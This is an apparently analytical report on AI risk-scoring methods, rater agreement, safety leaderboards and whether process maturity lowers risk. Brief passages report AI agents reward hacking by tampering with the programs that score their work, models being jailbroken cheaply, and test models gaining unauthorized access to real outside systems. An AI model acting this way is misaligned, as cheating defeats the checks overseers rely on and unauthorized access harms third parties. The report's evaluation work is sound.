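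*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) presents a method for scoring an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. A language model, with human help where needed, scores each action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent and privacy in each relevant context. AURA then converts the weighted average of these scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Under the paper's sample thresholds, the agent may go ahead if the score is below 30, needs some safeguard from 30 to 60, and must refer the action to a human above 60.

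In the worked example, an agent fills in sign-up forms on websites. The action scores 58, so the agent pauses, confirms which email address to use and verifies the user's identity. Two more points would have put the action in the top band. The 58 is an average that includes a score of 80 for consent, which is well above the top band's threshold. If the rule used the worst dimension instead of the average, a human would have to decide.

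AURA partly makes up for this by reporting how unevenly the risk is spread. In the worked case the variance is 0.07, so individual scores typically lie about 26 points from the average. Satta Chiris and Mishra advise a targeted review when the average is low and the variance is high. A user who receives only the label "medium" can't tell whether such a review is needed.

### CORTEX: grades, then numbers, then grades

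CORTEX, a scoring method for AI vulnerabilities, converts in both directions. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, multiply a likelihood from 0 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5, and convert the product with a curve to a value *U* between 0 and 1. Their default formula is:

CORTEX score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

The other five inputs, which also run from 0 to 1, are the sensitivity of the setting (*C*), governance (*G*), technical exposure (*T*), exposure through deployment (*E*) and residual risk (*R*). Scores of 0.85 or more are critical, 0.70 to 0.84 high, 0.50 to 0.69 moderate, 0.30 to 0.49 low, and anything below that minimal.

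Muhammad and colleagues apply the formula to 29 groups of vulnerabilities in a general-purpose chatbot. Four of the results show what the bands do:

| Vulnerability | Likelihood × impact | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users trusting a misleading interface | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0.438 | Low |
| Supply chain attack | 2 × 5 = 10 | 0.682 | Moderate |
| False outputs | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.705 | High |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.770 | High |

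False outputs and discriminatory outcomes get the same grade even though their scores are 0.065 apart, while false outputs and the supply chain attack get different grades with scores only 0.023 apart.

A vulnerability with zero likelihood still scores 0.438, because the five other inputs are the same for every vulnerability in this chatbot and contribute that much. Even the maximum likelihood and impact bring the total to only 0.770, so no vulnerability in this chatbot can be rated "minimal" or "critical". The curve adds to the compression. By Muhammad and colleagues' figures, raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to *U*, but raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. This is the reverse of their claim that the curve makes the worst combinations escalate disproportionately.

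The governance input shows an even clearer problem with conversion, because better governance raises the risk score. An organization with documented, repeatable AI management processes gets a *G* of about 0.75 to 0.90, one with externally audited processes gets 0.85 to 1.00, and *G* has a positive weight. If the hospital moved from 0.75 to 0.90 by passing an external audit, its score for a supply chain attack would rise from 0.682 to 0.705, or from "moderate" to "high". The likely cause is that *G* mixes how much oversight a system needs, which is greater for dangerous systems, with how much it gets, which doesn't make a system dangerous.

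Muhammad and colleagues also run simulations that vary the inputs at random, and the resulting scores have standard deviations of 0.011 to 0.015. These reflect the small variations they chose, such as 10% either way for likelihood and impact. If one assessor rated the likelihood of a supply chain attack at level 2 and another at level 3, their scores would be 0.682 and 0.730, a difference of more than three times the largest standard deviation.

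### Combining several kinds of risk

An AI system can do well on safety but badly on fairness or privacy, so assessors often have to combine grades for different dimensions. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (2024) examined how twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies and institutes do this. Half gave guidance on assigning numbers to at least some risks, mostly by attaching points to verbal grades. Far fewer explained how to combine the numbers. Those that did either took the worst score, averaged the scores, or added some scores and subtracted others. None of them adjusted the weights to the system's use, although fairness matters more in a hiring tool than in a spam filter, for example.

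Suppose the hospital compares two scheduling agents on safety, privacy, fairness and transparency, with grades from 1 (minor risk) to 4 (severe risk). Agent P gets 2 for everything, while Agent Q gets 4 for safety and 1 for the rest. The hospital could set maximum grades, such as 2 for safety and 3 for everything else.

| Rule | Agent P | Agent Q | Better agent | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
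| Weighted sum (equal weights) | 2.0 | 1.75 | Q | Equal steps between grades, and justified trade-offs between dimensions |
| Worst case | 2 | 4 | P | The same grade is equally serious in every dimension |
| Minimum requirements | Pass | Fail | P | A justified limit for each dimension |

Of these rules, only the weighted sum isn't legitimate for ordinal grades as they stand. If the grades are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, agent P still averages 2.0, but agent Q averages 2.75 and loses. The weighted sum is legitimate only if the hospital can show that the steps between grades are equal, or replaces the grades with quantities such as the expected number of patients harmed. It also lets good privacy make up for poor safety, which is a value judgement and may be unacceptable.

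The worst-case rule uses only the order of the grades, so renumbering them in the same way on every dimension, while keeping their order, can't change which agent ranks first. The rule assumes that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for safety, which has to be justified. It also treats an agent with one severe risk like an agent with four severe risks. NIST's guide similarly says that when separate risks are combined, the worst single impact usually sets an upper bound, but the bound can fail if several risks occur together or one keeps recurring.

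Minimum requirements rely on the fewest assumptions about the grades. The hospital only has to check whether each grade meets its own limit, and never has to compare privacy with safety. The staged maturity models use the same rule, since an organization reaches a level only after meeting every requirement. But the rule can't rank two agents that both pass. The hospital could use it to rule out agent Q, then compare the remaining candidates on measured quantities such as wrong cancellations per thousand bookings.

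The aggregation study recommends separate profiles for particular uses of AI, with weights that ethical, legal and domain experts agree on in advance. Assessors could depart from the weights if they gave reasons. This would make assessments of similar systems more consistent and the value judgements easier to see. However, agreed weights would not make the steps between grades equal, so a weighted sum of ordinal grades would still depend on the numbers assigned to the grades.

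### Where rough grades are good enough

Supporters of grades and matrices have a reasonable case. Talbot (2018) concedes that matrices have many limitations but values them for producing timely results in workshops and presenting complex data concisely. According to NIST's guide, the expert time and tools needed for a quantitative assessment can outweigh its benefits, and a quantitative result loses much of its rigor when subjective judgements are buried in it. A qualitative assessment with a few factors may be appropriate early in a system's life, when information is vague.

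Speed is a good reason to use grades when assessors are deciding what to examine next. If the hospital's staff list 40 risks in an afternoon, a matrix can help them find a handful that need proper study. Errors matter less at this stage, as long as someone also looks at rare but catastrophic risks, which a matrix tends to rank too low. Grades also work well when the risks differ greatly or when the decision has only two outcomes. NIST recommends writing down the reasons for each grade, which makes the judgements easier to repeat and challenge.

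Scarce data is a weaker reason for using grades instead of numbers. An assessor who can call a risk "moderate" must have some idea of how often the harm might happen, and can write that idea down as a range, such as 2% to 20% a year. The range avoids the false precision of "11.3%", as "moderate" does, but it also shows how unsure the assessor is, and the hospital can later check it against events. If the assessor can't give even a range, "unknown" is more accurate than "moderate".

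Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, while Krisper, whose research group is developing a quantitative alternative, would rather avoid them altogether. Krisper admits that quantitative methods can also omit important factors, and that it may take years to find out whether an estimate was right. Cox's advice is enough for a workshop that produces a list of risks to investigate, but a hospital that wants to claim it has cut its risk by a third, or to divide a budget in proportion to its scores, needs quantities that the grades don't contain.

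## Do different methods agree about the same thing?

A second opinion can help a hospital decide how far to trust a result. If another testing firm applies AIVSS to the flaw that scored 7.1 and gets a similar score, there is inter-rater agreement, meaning the result doesn't depend much on who did the scoring. If the other firm uses a different method and also finds the flaw severe, the evidence is stronger, because methods that work differently are less likely to share the same mistakes.

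Agreement among assessors shows that a result is reliable, but not that it is valid. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, for example if one measures how severe a flaw is and the other how likely attackers are to use it.

### Why agreement statistics differ

Exact agreement is the share of cases in which two assessors give the same grade. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by luck. If two assessors each label a random 95% of flaws "high", they will match on about 90% of the flaws.

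Three common statistics correct for luck. Each can be written as (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than chance. They differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement:

- Cohen's kappa, for two assessors, uses how often each assessor gives each grade.
- Krippendorff's alpha pools the grades of all the assessors. It works for any number of assessors, even if some of them skip cases.
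- Gwet's AC2 assumes that little of the agreement is luck when nearly all the grades are the same, because assessors who were guessing would spread their grades more widely.

In each of the two sets of 100 flaws below, two assessors give the same grade to 90 flaws and different grades to 10. Each assessor gives the higher grade in five of those 10.

| Set of flaws | Both "high" | Both "medium" | Exact agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC2 |
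|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades evenly spread | 45 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Nearly all "high" | 90 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the second set, chance agreement is 90.5% under kappa, slightly above the observed 90%, but 9.5% under AC2. Neither statistic is wrong. AC2 is high because the assessors rarely disagreed. Kappa and alpha are low because every time one assessor called a flaw "medium", the other called it "high", so the grades can't be used to identify the medium flaws.

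On a scale with more than two bands, assessors who nearly agree can get partial credit. Quadratic weighting gives them a large share of it, so two assessors one band apart on a four-band scale get 89% of the credit for a match.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the results. Kendall's tau is the share of case pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's rho measures how closely the ranks match. Both run from −1 to 1. If one assessor always grades one level higher than another, their rank correlation is 1 but their exact agreement is 0%. Rank correlation therefore suits methods with different scales, but it can't show whether "high" means the same on both.

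### The AIVSS rater study

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used AIVSS to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One rater had assigned all the scores, so they tested whether eight other raters, from universities and industry, would arrive at the same severity bands.

Aviv and colleagues selected 25 threats, including some near the boundary of the "high" band. Each rater assessed 15 of them: five that everyone rated and ten from one of two batches. For each threat, the raters answered the eleven CVSS questions and rated the agent on the ten AIVSS factors. The researchers then calculated the scores and bands, so raters' arithmetic mistakes couldn't cause disagreement.

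| Statistic | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic weights | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 0.923 | 0.846 to 0.980 |

The raters also matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5%.

The AC2 of 0.984 is close to perfect partly because of the generous weighting and the way AC2 treats uneven grades. Aviv and colleagues had set a target of at least 0.61 for the lower end of its interval, but they acknowledge that this benchmark comes from a convention for kappa that nobody has validated for weighted AC2. The interval for alpha is much less reassuring because it extends well below 0.67, the level under which Krippendorff's rule of thumb treats data as too unreliable for drawing conclusions. It is probably so wide because a few threats outside the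 most common band strongly affect alpha.

The study is good evidence that people who apply the same rubric to the same description of a threat usually reach the same band. But raters can agree on a band while disagreeing about the answers behind it. For the hospital's scheduling agent, one rater could give a flaw a CVSS score of 2.1 and another 7.0, and both would reach "high". The raters also didn't judge the threat multiplier or the mitigation factor, though strong mitigation alone cuts a score by a third.

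The raters also didn't have to investigate a real system, because the questionnaire specified the system's design. The two assessors who tested the ATLAS-aligned framework had to find their own evidence in public code, and they agreed exactly on only 60% of control scores. The questionnaire study compared ratings with one another, not with attacks or losses, so it can't show that threats in the "high" band are more dangerous than the rest.

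### Experts with a shared rubric and different standards

Experts can disagree even when they have been trained and use the same rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute calibration session, they independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of potential harm.

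The psychiatrists' agreement on severity was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.001. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers, was 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood. For severity, this means more than four-fifths of the variation came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. By the convention Jafari and colleagues use, anything below 0.40 is poor.

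Bunched ratings may explain part of this. One psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 out of 5, and the average deviation between raters on severity was at most 0.55 points for each of the four models. When most ratings are near one end of a scale, small differences can reduce alpha to zero, as they did for the flaws that were nearly all rated "high".

Bunching can't explain the disagreement over "boundaries", which covers how clearly an answer conveys the model's limits. One psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4 for boundaries, and another gave 163 of those same answers a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted any answer that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They were rating different things under the same name, so an average of 3 would not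 represent either view.

Jafari and colleagues regard such conflicts as irreducible differences in values. That is partly right, but a better rubric could ask two factual questions: whether the model said it was an AI, and whether it recommended professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the answers, even if they disagreed about which behavior matters more.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers where mistakes could be fatal. Their average deviation was 0.598 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. The AIVSS raters had an easier task because they judged features of a design, such as whether an agent remembers earlier sessions, whereas the psychiatrists had to judge how an unknown person in distress might react to a paragraph.

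### The halo effect

The psychiatrists' ratings of severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.914, although the rubric defines them separately. Some correlation is reasonable, because a harmless answer deserves a good rating on both. But Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk instead of judging each factor, which psychologists call the halo effect. When this happens in a risk matrix, the second rating adds little information because it mostly repeats the first.

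Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, report a stronger case from a global bank. A panel watched demonstrations of ten platforms for building AI agents, then scored them on nine dimensions, including memory, planning and explainability. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of ratings move together and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. That is suspiciously high for nine capabilities that are supposed to be distinct, though it would be welcome in a questionnaire about a single trait.

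Eight of the nine dimensions had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total score, while ease of use had 0.66. Ali and colleagues estimate that the panel measured roughly one and a half constructs instead of nine. They consider it possible but less likely that some platforms are simply better at everything, because the products have such different origins.

The panel's discussions led to the same ranking as its scores. Ali and colleagues don't treat this as independent confirmation, because the same people produced both. They also can't tell whether the panel members agreed with one another, because the bank didn't keep their individual scores. They recommend asking for separate evidence on each dimension, and scoring the dimensions in different sessions or with different specialists.

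### Four scoring systems and the same 600 flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared whole methods by applying four scoring systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed from April to July 2024. The flaws were in ordinary software such as Windows and Office, but the comparison matters for AI because AIVSS builds on CVSS, one of the four systems.

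| System | Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe is the flaw? | A formula based on fixed questions | 0 to 10 |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | Will attackers exploit it in the next 30 days? | A statistical model, updated daily, that uses data such as the flaw's age, online mentions and available attack code | Probability from 0 to 1 |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | What should the organization do? | A decision tree | Track, Track*, Attend or Act |
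| Exploitability Index | How likely are attackers to exploit it? | A neural network that reads the flaw's description, combined with the product's history of exploited flaws | 0 to 10 |

FIRST, the association behind CVSS, also maintains EPSS. The version of SSVC in the study comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Its result depends on whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control they gain, and how much is at stake for the organization's mission and the public. The last factor varies by organization, so Koscinski and colleagues calculated SSVC results for low, medium and high stakes. Two of the paper's researchers created the Exploitability Index, which is not the Microsoft rating of the same name.

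Microsoft supplied the CVSS scores, and an experienced security team answered the SSVC questions. Only 458 of the flaws had EPSS scores on the chosen date, July 9, 2024.

The systems ordered the flaws quite differently. By Kendall's tau, CVSS correlated weakly to moderately with both EPSS and the Exploitability Index, which correlated weakly with each other. Spearman's rho gave similar results. Pearson correlation, which measures the straight-line relationship between the scores themselves, was moderate between CVSS and the Exploitability Index and near zero between CVSS and the other systems.

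Koscinski and colleagues sorted the scores into bins to calculate kappa and alpha, using four bins for comparisons with SSVC and ten equal bins for the rest. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for all twelve pairings, and alpha was between −0.59 and 0.00.

The systems also gave top priority to different flaws. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Even that overlap was partly due to ties, which made some of the lists much longer than intended. The CVSS "top 20", for example, contained 198 flaws because so many had the same score.

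### Error, different questions or different bins?

The choice of bins explains much of the near-zero kappa. For example, three flaws with CVSS scores of 6.5, 7.5 and 9.1 might have EPSS scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. Both systems put them in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. But with ten equal bins, the CVSS scores fall in bins 7, 8 and 10 and the EPSS scores all fall in bin 1, so the bins never match and kappa is 0.

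The real scores had a similar pattern. Only four flaws were in the top three occupied bins for EPSS, while more than half of all flaws were in the top three for CVSS, so a kappa near zero was almost inevitable. It shows that 0.7 on EPSS and 7 on CVSS have different meanings, which was already clear from their definitions. Strongly negative alphas, such as the −0.45 for CVSS and EPSS, also arise when two systems use different parts of their scales.

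Bins don't affect the rank correlations, though, and those were weak to moderate. Koscinski and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the systems' different purposes, so a high CVSS score and a low EPSS score for the same flaw can both be correct.

Different purposes are a less convincing explanation for the weak correlation between EPSS and the Exploitability Index, because both are meant to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. EPSS covers only the next 30 days, which may account for some of the difference. The rest of the disagreement suggests that at least one of them ranks many flaws in the wrong order.

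Evidence of real attacks could show which system is wrong, but the study had little of it. Only 13 of the 600 flaws were in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws. CVSS gave 12 of them scores of 7 or more, but it rates many other flaws that highly too. EPSS gave nine of the 13 a probability below 0.1 and one a high probability. The other three had no EPSS score.

SSVC put all 13 in its top category when the stakes were high. But this success is circular, because the security team used the same CISA catalogue to answer SSVC's question about whether attackers already exploit a flaw.

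Koscinski and colleagues also checked the earlier EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in the catalogue. Only 19.9% had ever reached a probability of 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. They conclude that EPSS is unreliable as a predictor on its own. The missing scores are a weakness, but the low ones don't prove that EPSS is wrong. If 1,000 flaws each have a 2% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 20 of them, and all of those will have had low scores. A fair test would also include the flaws that nobody exploited.

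### Rankings of AI models and companies

Different tests can rank AI models differently even when the same firm runs them. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, which means that an agent cheats on an ordinary task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. Results for three models released in November 2026 agree perfectly in order:

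| Model | Chemical misuse: chance that one attempt succeeds | Biological misuse: chance that one attempt succeeds | Reward hacking: share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Three models, two of them from the same family, are too few to show that the tests generally agree. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places on reward hacking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. It may be, but a low cheating rate doesn't mean that a model will also be the best at resisting attackers.

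Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst. But on reward hacking, the two worst results came from closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

Small differences in rank may also be noise. The reward hacking test has 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant, and the interval around Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% extends from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the test were repeated, Claude Opus 5.5 could easily change places with a model that had a similar result, but it would be very unlikely to change places with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

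Some of the results that agree within the tracker are not independent. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's public attack competition in November 2026, and it also did badly on the prompt injection benchmark. But Gray Swan uses attacks from its competitions in its tests, so the two results may partly reflect the same attacks. Gray Swan's site also shows scores from Artificial Analysis, so anyone comparing the two firms needs to know which of them ran each test.

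*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a separate ranking from the research organization FAR.AI, allows a rough outside comparison. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while an attacker could break those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

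Anthropic and OpenAI therefore did better than Google and xAI here, and their newest models also did better on Gray Swan's reward hacking test. Two unrelated rankings of four companies would put the same pair on top by chance one time in six. The two rankings also covered different models, and one measured resistance to attackers while the other measured honest work when nobody is attacking.

The company ratings from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI ahead of xAI. Two rankings of three companies would match by chance one time in six. More importantly, both groups relied partly on the same documents, because SaferAI graded only the companies' safety frameworks, and those frameworks are one of the six domains in the institute's index. The institute's reviewers may also have known SaferAI's grades. If a company's framework makes its practice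 look better than it is, both ratings can be too high.

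## Does higher maturity go with lower risk?

Even if every auditor agreed that the hospital is at level 2, its managers would still want to know whether patients would be safer at level 3. Many readers of maturity assessments assume they would be, because they reason that better practices produce better controls and better controls reduce harm.

The first step fails when an organization writes policies that nobody follows, or earns its maturity level through practices that have little to do with the main hazard. Staff on one project may also ignore a process that the rest of the organization follows. In *CMMI-Based Process Improvement*, Goldenson, Liu and Qi (2006) set out to explain disappointing product delivery in high-maturity organizations as well as low-maturity ones. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University, where the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) originated.

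The second step can fail even if the controls stay exactly as they were, because risk also depends on conditions outside them. At the hospital, any of these changes could raise the risk without lowering the maturity level:

- **Exposure:** the number of patients who book through the scheduling agent rises from 1,000 a month to 50,000.
- **System capability:** a supplier's update lets the agent renew prescriptions as well as book appointments.
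- **Attackers:** someone publishes a wording that gets hidden instructions past the message filter.
- **Habit:** after months of correct requests, the receptionist approves cancellations without reading them.
- **Confidence:** managers feel reassured by the hospital's level and let the agent handle chemotherapy bookings.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests that a configuration mistake connected to the open internet. An outside partner had built the tests for Anthropic's Claude models, with instructions that described a simulation without internet access. In four cases, a model gained unauthorized access to a real outside system. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with the released versions. This is standard for such tests and reasonable when they are isolated, but it became dangerous once the models could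 reach the internet.

### Software process maturity and defects

Software companies have used the CMM long enough for researchers to check whether higher levels go with better products. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 products from a major IT company and found that those built at higher levels had higher quality. Working at a higher level took more effort, but having fewer defects to fix saved even more.

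An earlier conference paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), apparently covers the same 30 products. It reports on one division of the company from 1984 to 1996, while the division wrote 3.5 million lines of code for a planning system. Quality rose with each round of process improvement, but by less each time. If that pattern is general, moving from level 1 to 2 improves quality more than moving from level 4 to 5.

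Harter and Slaughter (2000), in *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, analyzed 31 to 33 products, apparently from the same company. Maturity clearly predicted quality during development and in the customer's acceptance tests, but the evidence was borderline for quality in production, with one-tailed p-values of 0.058 and 0.036 under two estimation methods.

The most detailed study, *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011), examined 7,545 defects in an inventory system that one company developed over 20 years, while the company rose from CMM level 1 to level 5. The study classed defects as severe if they crashed the system or stopped an important function from working. With each extra level, the probability that a defect was severe fell by about 14 percentage points for defects that users found in production, but by only 2.7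 points for those found during development.

The benefit also depended on the complexity of the software. The statistical model gives these shares of severe defects:

| Defects | Complexity of the software | Severe at level 1 | Severe at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in production | Low | 77% | 37% |
| Found in production | Average | 80% | 26% |
| Found in production | High | 83% | 17% |
| Found in development | Low | 61% | 60% |
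| Found in development | Average | 64% | 53% |
| Found in development | High | 66% | 45% |

These large differences are in the share of defects that were severe, not in the number of severe defects. If a product went from 100 defects, 80 of them severe, to 400 defects, 104 of them severe, the share would fall from 80% to 26% even though the number of severe defects rose. This probably didn't happen here, since other studies found that total defects fall as maturity rises. The share can also rise while the number of severe defects falls. Harter and colleagues mention that Hewlett-Packard cut its defect density sixfold over nine years but cut critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold, so severe defects made up a larger share of those that remained.

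The study has other limits. All the defects in a product share that product's maturity level, and the published averages imply only about 70 products, so the sample is much smaller than 7,545 independent cases. If a project spent half its time at level 2 and half at level 3, the researchers scored it as 2.5, which treats an ordinal scale as an interval scale. The company's maturity level also rose over two decades, during which its tools and staff may have improved for other reasons. The researchers checked for the effects of team experience, turnover and size, but their main models don't include the calendar year.

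The paper lists no funder. The company and its customer supplied the data and checked each other's records, and outside teams assessed the maturity levels, so neither the company nor the customer could easily make the results look better than they were. The earlier papers are less independent because at least one researcher on each worked at Carnegie Mellon.

Other favorable evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Diaz and Sligo worked at Motorola when they wrote *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (1997). They also cite Raytheon, which reported saving $4.48 million in 1990 on an investment of $0.58 million. Companies whose programs failed have less reason to publish. Goldenson was working at the institute that created the CMM when co-writing a review that found extensive evidence in favor of process assessments. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects from four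 organizations, but all were at level 5, so their data can't show how level 5 compares with level 2.

Together, these studies make it likely that a software company will produce fewer and less serious defects if it improves its own process. They are much weaker evidence that a level 4 company is safer than a different company at level 2. They also measure defects rather than harm, and a defect that is harmless in an inventory system can be fatal in a drug pump.

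### Security controls and breaches

Breaches are a more direct measure of harm than defects, but they are harder to study because organizations often improve their security after an attack. Suppose none of 1,000 companies has strong controls, and 200 of them suffer a breach in a year. Then 150 of the breached companies adopt strong controls, as do 100 of the other 800. In a survey at the end of the year, 60% of the companies with strong controls would have suffered a breach, compared with about 7% of those without, so the controls would look harmful even if they halved the chance of a future breach.

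In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues describe this problem in real data, where companies with more precautions often report more attacks. When they released the work as a discussion paper, they knew of no econometric evidence that spending on security made incidents less likely.

They tried to avoid this problem by using a government survey of Israeli companies that included questions about a cybersecurity directive. If the directive led some companies to take precautions regardless of their history of breaches, researchers can use it as an instrumental variable to isolate the effect of the precautions. This method works only if the directive affects incidents through precautions alone. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, regulators aimed the directive at companies that attackers already targeted more often.

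Commercial studies report larger and simpler effects. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker and risk adviser Marsh McLennan examined 12 controls, including tested backups, staff training and multifactor authentication. It matched hundreds of its customers' answers to a self-assessment questionnaire with its own records of cyber events. The strongest result was for automated hardening, which means using software to apply secure settings to servers and operating systems. Marsh McLennan reported that organizations that used it were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't.

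The hospital shouldn't expect a sixfold reduction from buying hardening software. Companies that automate their settings probably do many other things well, and the questionnaire answers are self-reported. The ratio also leaves out the starting risk, since falls from 30% to 5% and from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold. The company that did the study sells insurance and advice on cyber risk, although it also has a commercial reason to predict claims accurately.

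The result is still useful for designing a maturity model, because one of the 12 controls stood out by a wide margin and giving all 12 equal credit would hide that difference.

Gandal, Riordan and Bublil's *A New Approach to Quantifying* found meaningful correlations among incidents, vulnerabilities, precautions and other characteristics in data on just under 1,000 small and medium-sized UK companies. Bublil worked for Kovrr, which sells cyber risk models. The data cover each company at only one point in time, so they can't show whether the precautions or the incidents came first.

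Incident counts are also a weak measure of risk because organizations find more incidents when they search harder. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and found three cases of unauthorized access. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. A company with poor logs might have reported none, and would then look safer than Anthropic to assessors who compared only reported incidents.

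### Levels with failure rates attached

Safety engineers do use levels that correspond to numbers. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A SIL applies to a single safety function, such as a sensor, controller and valve that together shut off the gas when pressure gets too high. It specifies how rarely that function may fail dangerously:

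| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: average probability of failure when needed | Functions needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each safety integrity level (SIL) is ten times stricter than the one below, so the steps have a known size, unlike those between maturity levels. Engineers can also combine a SIL with other data to estimate risk. If pressure gets too high once every ten years, a SIL 3 function should keep explosions to less than one every 10,000 years on average. The SIL doesn't cover how often the pressure rises or how much damage an explosion would do, so engineers need separate data on both.

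Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from records of how often similar parts break. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and an input that triggers a mistake will cause the same failure every time it recurs under the same conditions. IEC 61508 accepts that engineers usually can't quantify protection against design mistakes as they can for random hardware failures, so it recommends stricter development and testing methods at higher safety integrity levels.

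Engineers disagree about whether software developed with the methods for SIL 3 can be treated as meeting the SIL 3 failure rate. Supporters argue that inputs arrive unpredictably, so software has a probability of failure in a given use even though its mistakes stay the same from one use to the next. They say strict methods should lower that probability by removing mistakes, and that no practical test could measure it directly at the highest levels. Critics reply that following a method doesn't produce a known failure rate. Two teams can follow the same process and leave different mistakes, and one mistake in code that runs every minute can matter more than fifty in code that almost never runs.

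Testing alone can support some reliability claims, but not the strictest ones. If software handles *n* independent, realistic demands without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its probability of failure is below about 3/*n*. About 3,000 successful demands are enough to support a probability below 0.001, the upper limit for SIL 3 in the first column. But showing that a continuously running function fails less than once in 10⁸ hours would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years, so engineers have to rely heavily on the development process and on judgement.

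The critics have the better argument about the failure rate. A strict process is a good reason to trust one program more than another, but estimating that rate requires evidence about failures. This objection is stronger for maturity levels, which don't even have a target rate. An AI agent is also harder to test in this way than a gas valve, because suppliers update its model and attackers look for inputs that the testers didn't try.

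### A low risk that good practice doesn't explain

None of these studies measured AI governance or AI incidents. To test the assumption for AI, researchers would have to record organizations' maturity levels first, then count later incidents relative to how much each system is used. The organizations would have to run similar systems and follow the same incident reporting rules. Comparing similar systems is especially important because AI capabilities change quickly.

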